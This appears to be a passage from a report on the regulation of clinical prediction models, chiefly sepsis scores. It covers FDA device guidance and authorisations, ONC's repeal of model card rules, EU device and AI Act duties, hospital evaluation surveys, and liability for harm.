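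The FDA also deleted a line under the third condition that had ruled out support for time-critical decisions. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that urgent alerts can still count as devices, contrary to some readers' interpretation, partly because several examples still treat time-critical software as a device. National Law Review adds that the FDA put new language about urgency and automation under the fourth condition, so the restriction has mostly moved. The new wording on routine vital signs also changes little, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, because the 2022 version already recognised the continuum between single and continuous readings.

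### Applying the test to three products

| | Sepsis score in a record system | Hypotension Prediction Index | Sepsis ImmunoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Routine vital signs, blood results, diagnoses | Arterial pressure wave | 22 clinical and laboratory values |
| Warning or risk period | Hours | Minutes | 24 hours |
| Condition it is most likely to fail | Fourth | First and fourth | Fourth |
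| Position | Probably a device under the guidance | FDA authorised it in 2018 | FDA authorised it in 2024 |

The record system's score is the hardest case. Its inputs may meet the first condition, but an alert that sends a nurse to a possible sepsis patient is time-critical. CITI Program, a training provider, also lists sepsis alerts among the FDA's examples of device software. The maker could reply that the alert only prompts an examination and leaves time to check the readings behind it. This argument is more convincing for a watchlist that someone reviews every few hours than for an alert on a nurse's phone.

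In practice, the FDA has not kept such scores off the market. The Sepsis ImmunoScore received FDA marketing authorisation in April 2024 and was, according to The Hospitalist, the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis to do so. By then Epic had released both versions of its sepsis model, the first six years earlier.

The Hypotension Prediction Index clearly counts as a medical device because it analyses a waveform. The FDA authorised it in 2018 through the De Novo route, for new types of device with low or moderate risk. Authorisation did not establish whether the index predicts hypotension better than the blood pressure already on the monitor, and Mulder and Rellum published direct comparisons only years later.

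### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

The ImmunoScore also took the De Novo route. Its maker, Prenosis, applied in May 2023, and the FDA granted the request on 2 April 2024 (FDA, 2024). The decision created a category for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis and placed it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The new category is further evidence that the FDA regards sepsis prediction software as a medical device, regardless of who sells it.

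MDedge's *FDA Approves AI Diagnostic Tool for Early Sepsis Detection* explains that the ImmunoScore combines blood markers with clinical data to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The FDA's category for such software allows alarms, but The Hospitalist notes that this product is not an alert mechanism. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the FDA's summary, doctors should not rely on such software alone to judge whether a patient has sepsis, or use it to monitor the response to treatment.

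The ImmunoScore is authorised for adults whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Its purpose is to help the doctor judge whether that suspicion is right. Predictions made after the culture is ordered suit this purpose but are of little use as early warnings. The product therefore cannot identify ward patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis.

Bhargava and colleagues developed ImmunoScore because no existing clinical rule or blood marker had become a routine standard. Their validation paper, *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (2024), reports an AUROC of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.86) in 698 patients from hospitals outside the development data. The second Epic model's higher figures are not comparable, because everyone in the ImmunoScore study was already suspected of having an infection. The validation result supports the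 score's accuracy as a diagnostic aid but does not show that patients do better when their doctors see it.

### Updating a device within agreed limits

A manufacturer that changes an authorised device may need new FDA permission, a requirement poorly suited to models that need regular retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another application.

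Under FDA guidance, a maker's plan for updating a model should describe the intended changes, explain how each will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. For a sepsis model, a hypothetical plan might allow yearly retraining on records from new hospitals, with the same inputs and forecast horizon. The maker could release an update only if sensitivity stayed at or above 60% and positive predictive value fell by no more than two percentage points in any age group. Extending the model to children would be a new use and need a new application.

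A plan for updating a model should require test data from records that the model's alerts did not affect. Otherwise, a retrained model could pass every test in the plan even if it no longer gives useful warnings it gave before. Hospitals also need notice of each update, because their own validation applied to the old version.

### The federal label for predictive tools

A second set of American rules applies to record systems, whether or not the FDA treats their models as devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems, and hospitals rely on the certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, makers of certified systems have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who paid for the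 tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. Makers also had to manage the tools' risks.

ONC has now repealed both duties. It first proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and, according to its fact sheet on the proposal, the whole "model card" requirement. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still repeals the model card requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, adds that the rule also ends makers' duty to keep reviewing and updating the model card information. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives 28 December 2026 as the main effective date, so both duties still apply in early December.

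ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance was costly, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. The first point is probably true, but bedside nurses were never the most likely readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the repeal, some because hospital purchasing and safety teams use the cards. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label.

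The argument about the FDA is weaker, because hospitals have used sepsis scores inside record systems for years without FDA authorisation. The remaining rule, on discrimination, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It covers a sepsis model that uses age, but does not require the hospital to find out whether the model is accurate for patients in general.

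The cards were also limited because they contained the maker's own results, and Epic's figures for its first sepsis model were far better than Michigan's. Still, a purchasing team that read how Epic had defined sepsis might have spotted the problem with the label. Hospitals can keep getting this information by requiring the 31 items in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, although small hospitals have less power to insist on this than large ones.

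### The European rules

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, even if a doctor can review its reasoning. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and in class III if that decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis predictor would probably be in IIb or III. Software that monitors vital signs is in IIb if a change in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger, which is true of a blood pressure predictor. An independent body must assess products in all three classes before they are sold.

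The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and sets further requirements for them. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, these include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. Hospitals must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and monitor how the system works.

These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the deadline for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those for triaging emergency patients, have an earlier deadline of 2 December 2027. That earlier deadline may therefore apply to a sepsis score that helps decide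 who is seen first in an emergency department.

The amendment may also reduce makers' duties under the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting the Act's requirements where they overlap with the device rules. Until the Commission uses it, makers cannot know exactly which AI Act requirements they will have to meet in 2028. The device rules apply in the meantime.

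### Who checks models in practice

As federal requirements shrink in the United States, much depends on what hospitals do voluntarily. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals therefore used predictive models without reporting a local accuracy test.

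Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to test models locally. This is worrying because small hospitals usually buy models developed elsewhere on different patients, so they need local tests at least as much.

Hospitals reported more evaluation in the following year's survey. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% after it went into use. Some of the rise may come from differences in how the two analyses counted evaluations. Both surveys also relied on hospitals' accounts of their own practice, and a "yes" could mean anything from a silent test on 100,000 patients to a look at the supplier's dashboard. Richwine and colleagues' 2025 survey found a similar level of use.

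### Who answers for harm

No US federal statute specifies who pays when a forecasting model contributes to an injury, and courts have decided few such cases. Judges mostly apply the ordinary law on negligence and defective products. Suppose the woman on the surgical ward dies of sepsis after a nurse dismisses the alert at 15:00, and her family sues.

A court would judge the nurse and doctor by what a reasonable clinician would have done. A low score would be a poor defence if the patient plainly looked ill, especially when the maker's instructions describe the score as only one factor. Dismissing an alert is not automatically negligent. If only 12% of a model's alerts are correct, as at Michigan, a clinician can reasonably doubt one, but should have a reason for doing nothing. The software will have recorded when the alert arrived and who closed it.

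A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and, in many states, for its own. Its own decisions include which model to use, what threshold triggers an alert and who receives it. In a lawsuit, a family's lawyer would ask whether anyone had tested the model at that hospital, and what the hospital did if the model performed poorly.

The maker is harder to sue. The family would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death, even though doctors and nurses made decisions in between. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a "product". Still, in *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the design of a hospital ordering system to proceed. FDA approval can protect a maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the agency's most demanding form of approval blocks many claims under state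 law. The FDA authorized the Hypotension Prediction Index and the ImmunoScore through the less demanding De Novo route, where that protection is much less certain. A supplier's contract may also require the hospital to cover some of the cost.

A new EU Product Liability Directive will make it easier for patients to claim compensation from the makers of these models. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Injured patients do not have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Makers can also be liable for failing to supply safety updates. A hospital can count as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. A hospital that plans to retrain a purchased model on its own patients' data should therefore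 first agree with the supplier who is responsible for the new version. Each country's own law still governs claims against doctors.
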